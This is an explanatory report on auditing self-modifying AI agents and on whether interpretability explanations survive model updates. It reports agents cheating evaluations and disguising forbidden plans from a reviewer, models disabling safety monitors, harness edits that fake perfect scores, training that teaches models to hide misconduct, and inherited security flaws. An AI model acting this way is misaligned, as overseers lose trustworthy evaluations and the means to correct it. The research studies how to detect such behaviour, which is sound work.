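The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks. If a method scores 0.8 on two benchmarks and 0 on a third, the ordinary average is 0.53 but the geometric mean is 0, so an agent can't do well by exploiting one test. The evaluator also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

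For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and, for almost every failure, to open-ended conversations with Petri. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers also had up to eight hours each to devise a method, and together they covered seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents tested roughly 150 methods per failure and kept the best. Picking the best of many noisy scores also overstates how well the winning method works.

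Another experiment comes closer to a system repairing its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The early version had received only some of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 examples, Sonnet 5 raised its score on Petri's audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. But because Sonnet 5 had been working to improve that same score, on the same ten failures, the result does not show that the early version became almost as well aligned as the released model in general.

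The company's researchers also caution that the method works only on failures that someone can already measure, and that benchmarks are rough guides to how a model will behave in use. They did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. They add that a lower rate of deception could mean that a model has become more honest or that it has learned to recognise this kind of test.

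Chen and colleagues' monitor also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Most often, an agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. Other agents built training data that imitated the benchmarks, or disguised a forbidden plan so that the automated reviewer would approve it. None of the methods that the paper reports as successes came from cheating. The true rate of cheating could be higher, because the monitor may have missed some cases. Chen and colleagues note that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

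### Does an AI auditor only move the problem?

People who need an AI auditor to understand a model also need a reason to trust the auditor. They could have another AI audit the auditor, but they would need a reason to trust that AI too.

The problem is worse if the auditors make the same mistakes. In Anthropic's study, Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and checked it for cheating. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique posted on LessWrong, says the evaluators in that model's safety assessment came largely from the same family of models, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. It adds that this does not show the model is unsafe.

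Suppose two auditors each miss 40% of flaws. If their mistakes are independent, together they will miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. If the second misses 90% of the flaws that the first misses, together they will miss 0.4 × 0.9 = 36%, so the second audit adds very little.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, describe how such errors could continue as each generation of AI helps to align the next. They argue that this could happen even if the AI systems are not sabotaging the work, because much alignment research requires judgements that are hard to check, and people and AI could overlook the same systematic errors. The developers would then have a convincing safety assessment for a model they had failed to align. This would be worse than knowing they had failed, because they would have no reason to stop.

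An AI auditor might also give correct explanations that nobody can follow. Chen and colleagues tried to prevent this by making each agent write a short paper about its method before seeing the results, while a monitor checked that the paper matched the code. The papers make human review possible, but there were 1,601 of them, and the methods became more complicated over time.

People can test an auditor's claim without trusting the auditor. If an AI auditor attributes a model's deception to a certain feature, someone else can ablate that feature on inputs the auditor did not choose. A mistaken explanation will often fail this test, even if every auditor believes it. But the test covers only the mechanism the auditor proposed, and an explanation that involves thousands of components might pass without anyone learning whether the model is dangerous. Barez and colleagues list false confidence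 from partial understanding among the risks of interpretability.

People can also judge an AI auditor by how reliably it finds flaws they have planted, without understanding how it reaches its conclusions. But this record supports trust only for flaws similar to the planted ones, and people can't plant kinds of flaw that nobody has thought of. Even small differences from the planted flaws can matter. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. An AI auditor may also share blind spots with the AI system that helped create the test. One Claude model wrote the conversations that taught half of the AuditBench models their behaviours, and another was the auditor.

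Checking a discovery may also be much easier than making it. In the sabotage audit, Petri generated thousands of conversations, but a person needed only a few of them to identify the saboteurs. A transcript of a model disabling a safety monitor is strong evidence regardless of who found it. Sheshadri and colleagues similarly found that thinking of the right hypothesis was harder than checking whether the evidence supported it.

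This advantage mostly disappears when the auditor claims that a model has no hidden flaw. No single transcript or feature can show that, so a person would have to judge whether the whole search was thorough enough. An auditor who approves an update to a self-modifying system has to make such a claim, because the update is safe only if it has not introduced a new flaw.

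## Does an explanation still hold after the model has changed?

An auditor who has explained version *t* of a system can either repeat the whole analysis on version *t*+1 or check whether the old explanation still works. Checking takes much less work, and if the system changes every day, there may not be time to repeat the analysis.

The closest evidence on reuse comes from models that people changed by training them longer, adapting them to a new purpose or building successors, so applying it to systems that change themselves is an inference. In their survey, Pu and colleagues similarly separate findings about recursive self-improvement from evidence about related systems. The inference is strongest for a system that retrains itself with ordinary methods, and weaker for one that invents its own methods or whose updates have to pass the auditor's tests.

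### More training

The smallest change to a model is a little more training. Developers save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, during training. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) follows circuits through 300 billion tokens of training, using checkpoints from Pythia, a family of open language models. It covers four simple tasks, including the Mary and John sentences and subject–verb agreement, in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights.

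Individual attention heads changed function during training. In the model with 160 million weights, one head began to work as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Towards the end of training, a head in a later layer replaced the main head for continuing sequences (such as 11, 12). The model still did the tasks about as well as before.

The overall algorithm was more stable. For the Mary and John sentences, some heads detect which name appears twice, others direct attention away from it, and the name movers copy the remaining name. At each checkpoint, the researchers ablated the heads with a given role and compared the effect to that of ablating everything that could feed into the same step. The heads with the expected roles generally accounted for more than 50% of the effect, and for more than 70% in the last step. These percentages stayed steady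 once the circuit had formed, even when heads swapped roles.

An explanation that describes a model's algorithm can stay true after one that names a particular head has become false. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should describe mechanisms at a level that stays the same through training, and give "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" as an example of the wrong level. But an auditor still has to name components to test an explanation, because ablation and patching act on specific components. Tigges and colleagues had to find the relevant heads again at every checkpoint. Knowing the algorithm makes this search easier because the auditor knows what to look for, but the search is still necessary.

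They analysed the algorithm in this detail for only one task and one family of models, and they warn that harder tasks may allow more solutions. Even among their simple tasks, the circuit for choosing "he" or "she" changed considerably late in training. Barez and colleagues describe synthetic experiments in which small models first learned to pick up patterns from the prompt, then relied on what they had memorised in their weights. Training error kept falling during this switch, so an auditor who tracked only training error would have missed it.

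A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's activations, such as whether a statement is true. The usual score is the AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) tested probes that predict how well a model will do on benchmark questions. One design, trained at step 200,000 of a training run, still had an AUC of about 0.75 at the last checkpoint. Another design's AUC fell from 0.67 to 0.56 on later checkpoints. How long a probe stays accurate therefore depends on its design as well as on how much the model has changed.

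### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training for a narrower purpose, such as following instructions or doing arithmetic. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied how the model Llama-7B keeps track of objects. Their prompts list the contents of seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q") and end with "Box F contains the". They found a circuit of 72 attention heads that did this task as accurately as the full model. They then tested the same heads in three models fine-tuned from Llama-7B, either by them or by other teams. Faithfulness here is the circuit's accuracy divided by the full model's.

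| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy of full model | Accuracy of original circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic (small set of added weights) | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic (all weights) | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Random circuits of the same size scored almost zero, so the old explanation had clearly carried over. But when the researchers searched again in the two arithmetic models, they found circuits of 175 heads that contained nearly all of the original 72. An auditor who only rescored the old circuit might have accepted its score of 0.88 and never examined the other hundred or so heads.

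Llama-7B could already do the box task fairly well before fine-tuning. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, suspected that this was why its circuit survived, so they fine-tuned models on mathematical tasks the models initially did badly. The circuits kept most of their components, but the connections between them changed at two to three times the rate of the components. The changes became smaller as training went on. Some of the change in connections may be the variation that appears when analysts repeat a search on an unchanged model. Still, a system that retrains itself will often do so to gain a skill it lacks, so these tasks are a closer comparison than the box task.

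Whether an explanation still holds also depends on the fine-tuning method. According to a 2026 study by Nguyen and colleagues, some methods give a model a new mechanism for refusing requests. Refusal is one of the behaviours an auditor is most likely to have explained.

Counting shared connections is a poor way to find out whether an old circuit still works. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, studied anchoring, where an irrelevant number in the prompt pulls a model's estimate towards it. They found circuits in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and the instruction-tuned version of each. The circuits of the base and instruction-tuned versions shared 64–66% of their connections. Within a single model, the circuits for low and high numbers shared only slightly more, 66–71%, yet were nearly interchangeable.

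The results were much less consistent between versions. For low numbers, the original Qwen model's own circuit had a faithfulness of 0.917, but the circuit from the instruction-tuned version scored only 0.291 on the original model. An auditor would usually want to apply the old version's circuit to the new version. The original Llama circuit scored 0.166 on the instruction-tuned model, although even that model's own circuit scored only 0.408. For high numbers, circuits often transferred between versions almost as well as they did within one model. Owusu and colleagues conclude that researchers may need to check interventions again after instruction tuning.

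Explanations that name single neurons hold up less well. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) compared circuits of 200 neurons in the original and instruction-tuned versions of two small models. For subject–verb agreement, the task in the keys example, the two versions of Llama-3.2-1B shared 39 of the 200 neurons, and the two versions of Qwen2.5-3B shared 24. Across three tasks the overlap was 8–29%, although the neurons stayed concentrated in the same layers. As with connections, some of the difference may come from the search method.

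A sparse autoencoder trained on the old model can often still rebuild the new model's activations. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) summarises two tests of this. In 2024, Kissane and colleagues applied an autoencoder trained on the original Mistral-7B to its chat version. It preserved 98.85% of the chat model's ability to predict the next word, compared with 99.01% for an autoencoder trained on the chat model itself. On Gemma v1 2B, the old autoencoder worked poorly. In 2026, Galichin and colleagues tested three more model families and found that old autoencoders rebuilt the chat models' activations 7–8% worse. The old features were still relevant, but they became active in different patterns. An auditor would therefore have to recheck the features' labels, even if the autoencoder still seemed to work overall.

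### Probes on successor models

A bigger change is distillation, where developers train a model on many answers written by a stronger one. Tsatsos trained probes on four original models to recognise harmful requests. The training set paired harmful prompts with harmless ones that use the same alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" Tsatsos then applied each probe, unchanged, to two successors of its model: a reasoning model distilled from 800,000 samples and the developer's instruction-tuned version.

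The direction in the activations that separates harmful from harmless prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. This is because a probe that uses the old direction still measures cos θ of the gap between the two groups after a rotation of θ, if nothing else has changed. For a 30° rotation, that is 87% of the gap. If the two groups were far apart before the rotation, losing the other 13% changes the ranking of very few prompts. In the distilled models, the rotation alone would have left 82–86% of the gap, and the probes actually kept 88–98%.

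This is encouraging for auditors who want to reuse probes, with two reservations. First, on a second set of prompts, the probes flagged 29–42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. The probes were therefore responding partly to alarming language, which is easy to recognise in any model because the words in the prompt don't change. Second, the AUC measures only the order of the scores. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the AUC stays the same, but a monitor with a fixed alarm threshold will raise more false alarms.

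A probe can also keep working when the model starts to use the information differently. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared six open models with versions that had undergone post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The models had to judge whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers did not, and often ranked the texts the wrong way round. Post-training made these answers worse on average, but it improved answers on a different task, judging whether negated statements were true. In both tasks, the information was available inside the models before and after post-training.

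For the German texts, Laubrock traced the change in two models by copying activations from one checkpoint to another. From the middle layers onwards, the change was in the activations at the positions after the text, where the model processes the question and forms its answer, and not in those of the text itself. An auditor who probed only the text's activations in these layers could have missed the change.

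Adding only 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to the fine-tuning data improved the model's judgements of newspaper and textbook passages but reversed its judgements of chat messages. A system that corrects its mistakes by training on a small batch of examples could cause a similar side effect, even if every example is correct.

### New models and new architectures

A successor trained from scratch has new weights, even if its architecture is the same, so its components have no obvious counterparts in the old model. An auditor can hope to reuse at most a description of the algorithm. Tigges and colleagues found much the same algorithm for the Mary and John sentences in Pythia models of different sizes, although the smallest model they analysed in detail lacked one type of head that the others used. But Biderman and colleagues cite studies in which similar models differed in their behaviour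 in edge cases and even in their general mechanism.

Probes seem to transfer only between models that share a base model. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues used probes to detect "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to behave normally until a trigger appeared. The probes worked across models with different hidden goals if the base model was the same, but failed when it differed.

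Even when the new model has a different architecture, an auditor can use methods that compare features to investigate whether the two models represent the same concepts. We have far less evidence about changes of architecture than about fine-tuning, and Barez and colleagues list transfer beyond transformers among the field's open problems.

### Comparing two versions directly

Model diffing compares two models to find what has changed, so that an auditor can concentrate on the differences. One common tool is the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that learns a single set of features for both models.

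The analyst first runs both versions on the same text and records their activations, $a_t$ and $a_{t+1}$. The crosscoder combines them into one list of feature strengths, $z$, and uses that list to rebuild the activations of each version:

$$z = \sigma(E_t a_t + E_{t+1} a_{t+1} + b)$$

$$\hat a_t = D_t z + c_t \qquad\qquad \hat a_{t+1} = D_{t+1} z + c_{t+1}$$

Training adjusts the matrices $E$ and $D$ and the constants $b$ and $c$ to make both reconstructions accurate, while σ and the training objective keep most features inactive. Each version has its own matrices, so the two models can differ in architecture and number of activations.

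Each feature *i* now has two directions, $d_{t,i}$ in the old version and $d_{t+1,i}$ in the new one. Their lengths show how much the feature contributes to each reconstruction:

$$r_i = \frac{\lVert d_{t+1,i}\rVert}{\lVert d_{t,i}\rVert + \lVert d_{t+1,i}\rVert}$$

A feature with lengths 0.9 and 0.9 has an *r* of 0.5, so both versions share it. A feature with lengths 0.02 and 0.98 has an *r* of 0.98 and appears to be new. The analyst reads the passages that activate this second feature most strongly, guesses what it represents, and changes its strength in the new model to see whether the behaviour changes.

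Some of these differences are false. Crosscoders often keep features inactive by penalising their total strength. This penalty can outweigh the benefit of representing a feature's small contribution to one version, so the crosscoder drops it and the feature looks exclusive to the other version, although both have it. Dumas and colleagues reduced this problem in 2025 by keeping only the strongest features instead of penalising strength, but Barez and colleagues warn that false differences may remain.

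A crosscoder may also show a false difference when a feature's direction turns during fine-tuning, with one feature seeming to disappear and another to appear. This could be misleading, since the probes for harmful requests still worked after the direction they relied on had turned by as much as 35°. Barez and colleagues therefore advise treating a supposedly new feature as a hypothesis. Even a feature that really is new may have no effect on behaviour, and it may be possible to trigger a feature in the old version even if it seems absent there.

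A 2024 procedure by Bricken and colleagues helps separate the effects of new weights from those of new text. The analyst trains an ordinary autoencoder on the old model, then continues training it on the old model with the fine-tuning data, the new model with the old data, and finally the new model with the fine-tuning data. Only features unique to the last combination are likely to come from the fine-tuning. For a long series of versions, SAE-Track starts training each version's autoencoder from the previous version's autoencoder, which keeps features matched across versions.

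All of these methods compare features, so they could miss a new circuit built from old features. If retraining gave the model in the keys example a second route for the plural signal, its list of features might not change. A 2026 method by Hu and colleagues partly addresses this by learning a correction that makes parts of the old model compute what the new one computes. An auditor without access to the weights can compare answers instead. Kempf and colleagues had a language model summarise the differences between two models' responses to the same prompts, and on many measures this worked as well as comparing autoencoder features.

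### When training weakens the evidence

Most of these changes had nothing to do with the auditor's tests, but training can also reward a model for passing them. Penalising visible signs of misconduct, for instance, can teach a model to hide those signs. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that a probe left unchanged during such training stopped working, but a probe refitted to the changed model could still detect harmful content.

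A model's written reasoning is subject to the same pressure, which is one reason OpenAI can rely on it less and less. A successor may therefore score better on alignment tests while the evidence behind those scores gets weaker.

A self-modifying system could in effect train against a probe without anyone intending it. This could happen if an update has to pass the probe before the system accepts it, and the system learns from its rejections. An auditor can reduce the risk by keeping some tests out of the acceptance procedure and by refitting probes after each update. Refitting requires new examples with labels the auditor knows are correct, which offsets some of the work saved by reusing a probe.

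### How long would an explanation last?

Suppose an explanation survives each update with a probability of 0.99, and that updates are independent. The probability that it survives 100 updates is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

An auditor who checked an explanation once and then relied on it for 100 model updates would more likely than not be using a false explanation. For an explanation to have a 90% chance of remaining true after 100 updates, it would need about a 99.9% chance of remaining true through each one.

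The figure of 0.99 is only an assumption, and real updates are not independent. A system that retrains itself the same way each time will tend to alter the same parts. Suppose half of an auditor's explanations concern parts that the updates never touch, and each of the other half has a 0.98 probability of surviving each update. The average probability of surviving the first update is still 0.99, but about 57% of the explanations survive all 100. If an explanation survives one update, that is now evidence that it will survive the next.

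Updates also differ in size. Suppose 99 small updates each have a 0.999 probability of leaving an explanation intact, and one redesign has a probability of only 0.1. The average is again 0.99, but the explanation has about a 9% chance of surviving all 100 updates.

Small changes can also add up. Suppose each update turns the direction a probe relies on by 1°. If every turn is the same way, the direction has moved by 90° after 90 updates, and the old probe can no longer detect what it was built to detect. Random turns would mostly cancel out in a space with thousands of dimensions, leaving the direction less than 10° from where it started. An auditor who compared each version only with the previous one would find a harmless-looking 1° change every time. It is therefore safer to also compare each version with the one the auditor originally examined.

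A measured survival curve would replace the assumed 0.99. An auditor would verify a large number of explanations on one version, test them unchanged on each later version, and record what share still held after one update, two updates and so on. The probability of lasting *n* updates is then

$$P(n) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} P(\text{survives update } k \mid \text{survived all earlier updates})$$

which doesn't require the updates to be independent or alike. The auditor would need separate curves for harness edits, retraining and redesigns, and repeated analyses of an unchanged version to show how many explanations fail by chance.

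Whether a circuit counts as surviving fine-tuning depends on the faithfulness threshold, so the auditor has to set that threshold in advance. The box-tracking circuit survived in one of the three fine-tuned models at a threshold of 0.9 and in all three at 0.85.

Establishing a high survival rate also takes a lot of evidence. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of explanations fail at an update, an auditor would have to test 299 of them, chosen at random, and find no failures. The circuit experiments described above each covered at most a handful of behaviours. Pythia's saved checkpoints would be convenient for trying the method on a larger scale, since anyone can download them.

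A survival curve from Pythia would still describe a model that people trained with a fixed procedure. For a self-modifying system, the auditor would have to measure how well explanations survive across the system's own versions, and start again whenever the update mechanism changed. Pu and colleagues warn that such a change may invalidate earlier verification results, which would include the survival curve.

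## What have audits of agents that rewrite themselves shown, and what have they not tested?

Several research groups have released self-modifying agents and records of their versions. Auditors need both to measure how long an explanation of such a system stays accurate. Most of these agents edit their own harnesses but leave the language model inside unchanged. So far, auditors have examined the code, instructions and logs that the agents produce.

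### How an agent rewrites itself

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that improves itself by rewriting its own code. A Gödel machine is a theoretical AI that rewrites its code only after proving that the change will help. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) instead makes the change and then tests the result. It keeps an archive of agents, starting with a language model that has one tool for running commands and another for editing files. Each round has four steps.

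1. The system picks a parent from the archive. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but it can pick any of them.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at coding tasks and proposes one improvement.
3. The parent treats this proposal as an ordinary programming job and writes the change into its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten coding tasks, and more if it does well. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

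The researchers ran 80 rounds over about two weeks on SWE-bench, a benchmark where agents edit existing Python projects. The share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50%. Among other changes, the agent learned to replace single lines instead of whole files, and to make several attempts at a task before choosing the best. Two of the final agent's ancestors scored worse than their parents, so an auditor who looked only at changes that raised the score would miss part of the agent's history.

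The agent's underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, never changed. When the researchers swapped in the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 19.0% of 200 tasks in the first harness and 59.5% in the final one. Most of the system's gains were therefore in its code, which people can read.

The DGM cannot edit its rules for choosing parents or the step that turns logs into proposals, both of which people wrote. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made the proposal step editable. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which writes the next version of both. The meta agent can therefore change how it will make later changes. Some meta agents gave themselves a lasting memory and a way to track performance across versions.

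Zhang and colleagues tested whether letting the meta agent change mattered by running the same system with a fixed one. On a task where the agent predicts whether a conference accepted a paper, the fixed version had a median test score of 0.0 and the editable version 0.71. Part of that gain is less impressive than it looks, because the first agent scored zero only for giving its answers in the wrong format. In the main experiments, the language model, the evaluation and the rule for choosing parents all stayed fixed. The researchers say their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

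### Tampering in five released systems

The DGM's developers monitored its changes and reported no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (September 2026), Wang, Zhang and Shao searched the records of the DGM and four other systems for a broader kind of problem they call "harness tampering", which covers edits that raise measured performance without improving ability, or that break a rule the harness ought to follow. In their opening example, two lines in an otherwise harmless change replace the agent's real accuracy with a perfect score just before the harness saves it. The definition doesn't require intent, so a careless mistake can count as tampering.

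Their taxonomy records where in the harness an edit does damage and which of seven obligations it breaks. The harness has five roles: execution (running an agent), evaluation (scoring it), selection (deciding which agents to keep), recording (storing versions and results) and propagation (passing material to later versions).

| Obligation | What the auditor asks |
|---|---|
| Measurement validity | Does the score measure what it claims to measure? |
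| Representational fidelity | Does the record match what happened? |
| Procedural integrity | Did the computation or decision follow the required procedure? |
| Authorization and access | Did the action stay within its permitted limits? |
| Protected artifacts | Are protected files and data intact? |
| Provenance | Does each result carry the right version, run and source? |
| Completeness | Is every required item present? |

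The false perfect score breaks representational fidelity, and it does so in the recording role.

To test auditors, the researchers needed changes that they already knew did or did not break an obligation. They took real changes from runs of the DGM, Hyperagents and AFlow (a system that searches for better workflows) and had the AI model GPT 5.6 Sol insert pairs of edits. Both edits in a pair went in the same place and seemed to serve the same purpose, but only one broke an obligation. Because the same model wrote both, an auditor could not identify the violation just by recognising the model's style. People checked some of the pairs.

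In one test, the auditor saw a particular edit and had to decide whether it was tampering and, if so, what kind. In the other, it had to find the tampering within the whole change.

| Auditor | Right about whether an edit is tampering | Right role | Right obligation | Tampering edits found | Harmless edits flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 49.6% | 10.7% | 8.0% | 7.6% | 8.5% |
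| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 47.6% | 49.5% | 84.2% | 9.4% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 87.6% | 46.8% | 52.3% | 86.7% | 9.3% |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 89.6% | 45.1% | 52.3% | 74.9% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 56.0% | 11.9% | 10.1% | 24.8% | 0.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained for the task | 53.5% | 51.5% | 50.7% | 83.4% | 81.2% |

The best auditors recognised tampering about nine times in ten when they knew where to look, but named the right obligation only about half the time. An auditor who gets the obligation wrong may repair the wrong thing. The small Qwen model found most of the tampering, but it also flagged most of the harmless edits, so someone would have to recheck nearly everything.

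Wang and colleagues then ran Luna on the systems' published records because it cost about $8 on the second test, compared with $244 for Sol. Besides the three systems already mentioned, they examined ADAS, which designs new agents, and ScientistOne, which does automated research. ScientistOne does not evolve its own harness, but its agents edit their workspaces and shared settings.

| System | Iterations with at least one finding | Findings per iteration | Findings carried by the final best agent (average) |
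|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | unknown |
| Hyperagents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| DGM | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

In the DGM and Hyperagents, some findings from the first ten iterations were still present in the final agent, 80 to 100 iterations into the run. The type of tampering also differed between systems. In Hyperagents, 59% of findings concerned evaluation. But the published experiments kept the official evaluation fixed, so some of these edits may have affected only scores the agents calculated for themselves. Recording problems were prominent in the DGM, and almost half of AFlow's findings concerned provenance.

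These figures depend on one AI auditor, and the published records come with no verified answers. Luna flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits in the test. If it made the same error on ordinary edits, and made it independently each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in a change with ten harmless edits would be

$$1 - 0.937^{10} \approx 0.48$$

The true chance is probably lower, because the harmless edits in the test closely resembled tampering. But Luna also missed about a quarter of the planted tampering. The researchers inspected a sample of its predictions by hand, but the table is still only a count of suspected cases. Comparisons between systems are also uncertain, because a system that makes larger changes gives the auditor more opportunities for false alarms.

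The audit also examined each change separately, so an auditor who misses a bad edit in round 5 can find it later only by rereading the whole harness.

### A security flaw passed to successors

In 1984, Ken Thompson described a compiler (a program that turns source code into software) that put a hidden flaw into each new version of itself, even if the source code was clean. Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, asked whether self-modifying agents could inherit a flaw in a similar way. In their scenario, an attacker controls only the benchmark that the agent uses to improve itself.

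The flaw concerns certificates, which let a program confirm that it has reached the right website. The researchers built a benchmark that an agent could pass only by writing programs that skip this check. They evolved three kinds of agent on it: Hyperagents, the DGM, and SICA, which rewrites the instructions it gives to its own coding agent. They then tested the evolved agents on ordinary tasks where the check would have worked. The agents' language models stayed fixed throughout.

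SICA and Hyperagents wrote themselves standing instructions to skip the check. After four or five generations, they skipped it in all 30 solutions to the ordinary tasks, in every run. Agents that had evolved on a clean version of the benchmark never skipped it. The flaw also appeared when the connection was a minor part of a larger task, such as fetching a user's profile picture.

In early trials, the DGM never built a tool that produced the flaw, apparently because its instructions happen to discourage changes that suit only one kind of task. The researchers then changed those instructions, which a real attacker in their scenario could not do. With the model Qwen3.5, the altered DGM produced the flaw in all 30 solutions in both runs. With gpt-oss-120b, it built a flawed tool in one of two runs but never used it. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it at most added an option to skip the check, and it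 kept writing safe code.

But Sonnet 4.5 produced the flaw every time inside SICA and Hyperagents. Because all three systems used the same weights, an auditor who examined only the model could not have predicted which system would be unsafe.

Roesner and Kohno next tried to remove the flaw by letting affected agents evolve further on other benchmarks. The table shows how many solutions out of 30 were unsafe.

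| Benchmark for further evolution | DGM (altered) | SICA | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same poisoned benchmark | 29 | 30 | 29 |
| A clean version of the same tasks | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| A general security benchmark with an added certificate task | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| A benchmark designed to penalise this flaw | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The clean version did not help because a program that skips the check still works on an honest website, so the agent loses no points. The general security benchmark failed because its certificate task did not mention secure connections, so half the time the agent passed without triggering the flawed instruction. Only a benchmark that the researchers designed knowing about the flaw made much difference.

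Even then, only Hyperagents deleted the bad instruction. The altered DGM built a second, safe tool but kept the old one and sometimes used it. SICA narrowed its instruction to certain certificates. All 30 of its solutions were safe, so an auditor who tested only its outputs would have concluded that the flaw was gone, but reading its instructions would have revealed what remained.

AI reviewers inside the system were not a reliable safeguard. SICA has a committee of three reviewers, and in the Qwen runs all three supported disabling the check in every case because doing so raised the score. In the Sonnet run, the agent called this a "security anti-pattern" and proposed a fix, but the committee asked only for simpler wording and the instruction survived. When the researchers added a reviewer told to veto insecure changes, it approved the flaw in the first generation, reasoning that the flaw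 applied only to test environments. It objected in the second generation, and all the solutions after that were safe.

The experiments are small, with one or two runs per condition, and ordinary code-scanning tools would easily spot this flaw. A second flaw, which disables a check on digital signatures, spread less consistently, appearing in 43 of 48 solutions from the altered DGM, 35 from Hyperagents and 15 from SICA. Despite these limits, the experiments refute the assumption that an inherited flaw will disappear once its cause is gone.

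### From written rules to internal computation

An agent's written rules can be wrong even when they improve its results. In *CogRSI* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote its own rules for working out what characters in a story know, and kept a rule only if accuracy improved. To check the rules themselves, the researchers had two other models translate each one into code, then ran the code on thousands of small invented worlds with known answers. A rule failed if both translations gave the same wrong answer in a situation within the rule's stated scope.

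Of the 573 rules the system proposed, 286 failed and 44 passed. The rest were ambiguous or almost never applied. So 87% of the rules the audit could decide were wrong in at least one case. One rule was that a character who is in the room knows what happens there, which is false if the character is asleep. Accuracy did not show which rules were wrong. With one set of learned rules, the model got 96.6% of new story pairs right, compared with 94.5% with a principle written by experts.

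A model can benefit from a false rule if it does not follow the rule literally. For example, it may take "in the room" as a reminder to check who saw what, and still treat a sleeping character as unaware. Reading the rule does not tell an auditor how the model uses it, because the rule is part of the model's input. To find that out, the auditor would have to examine the model's internals.

Wang and colleagues audited code, Roesner and Kohno tested outputs and read the agents' instructions, and Zheng and colleagues checked the content of written rules. None of the studies above verified an explanation of a model's internal computation on one version that an agent had made of itself and then tested that explanation again on the next version. Pu and colleagues find a similar imbalance in work on reusable improvement mechanisms, which concentrates more on gains in ability than on whether constraints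 and human intervention still work.

When an agent rewrites its instructions but keeps its weights, an explanation still holds for the inputs on which the auditor verified it, but the new instructions change those inputs. Suppose an auditor has explained how a model decides to include the certificate check under its original instructions. Under the new ones, the same components might still favour the check but be outweighed by a stronger signal from the instructions, or they might no longer be active. The outputs would be equally unsafe in both cases. Patching activations between the two versions could help to distinguish these cases, and would be fairly easy because both versions share every component.

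A system that retrains itself is harder to test because its components may also change. The DGM's developers imagined agents that rewrite their own training scripts, but left this for later because of its cost and complexity.

### The experiment that is missing

If explanations start to fail after a system revises its update mechanism, the new mechanism may be responsible, or the explanations might have failed anyway. Pu and colleagues propose separating such effects with "paired continuations", in which the original and revised mechanisms both continue from the same state with equal budgets. The researchers separately count the resources used to produce the revision.

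To apply this to interpretability, an auditor would verify a large set of explanations on one version, then copy that version several times, including its code, memory and weights. Some copies would continue under the old mechanism and others under the new one, with the same tasks, computing power and number of updates. The system would not be able to edit the evaluator or anything it runs on. After each update, the auditor would test the old explanations unchanged and search for new ones, since an old circuit can keep working after the model has gained another way to produce the same behavior.

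A third group of copies should make no updates at all, to show how many explanations fail merely because the auditor repeats the test on new prompts. Let $S(n)$ be the share of explanations that still hold after *n* updates. The total loss under the revised mechanism is then

$$1 - S_{\text{new}} = (1 - S_{\text{none}}) + (S_{\text{none}} - S_{\text{old}}) + (S_{\text{old}} - S_{\text{new}})$$

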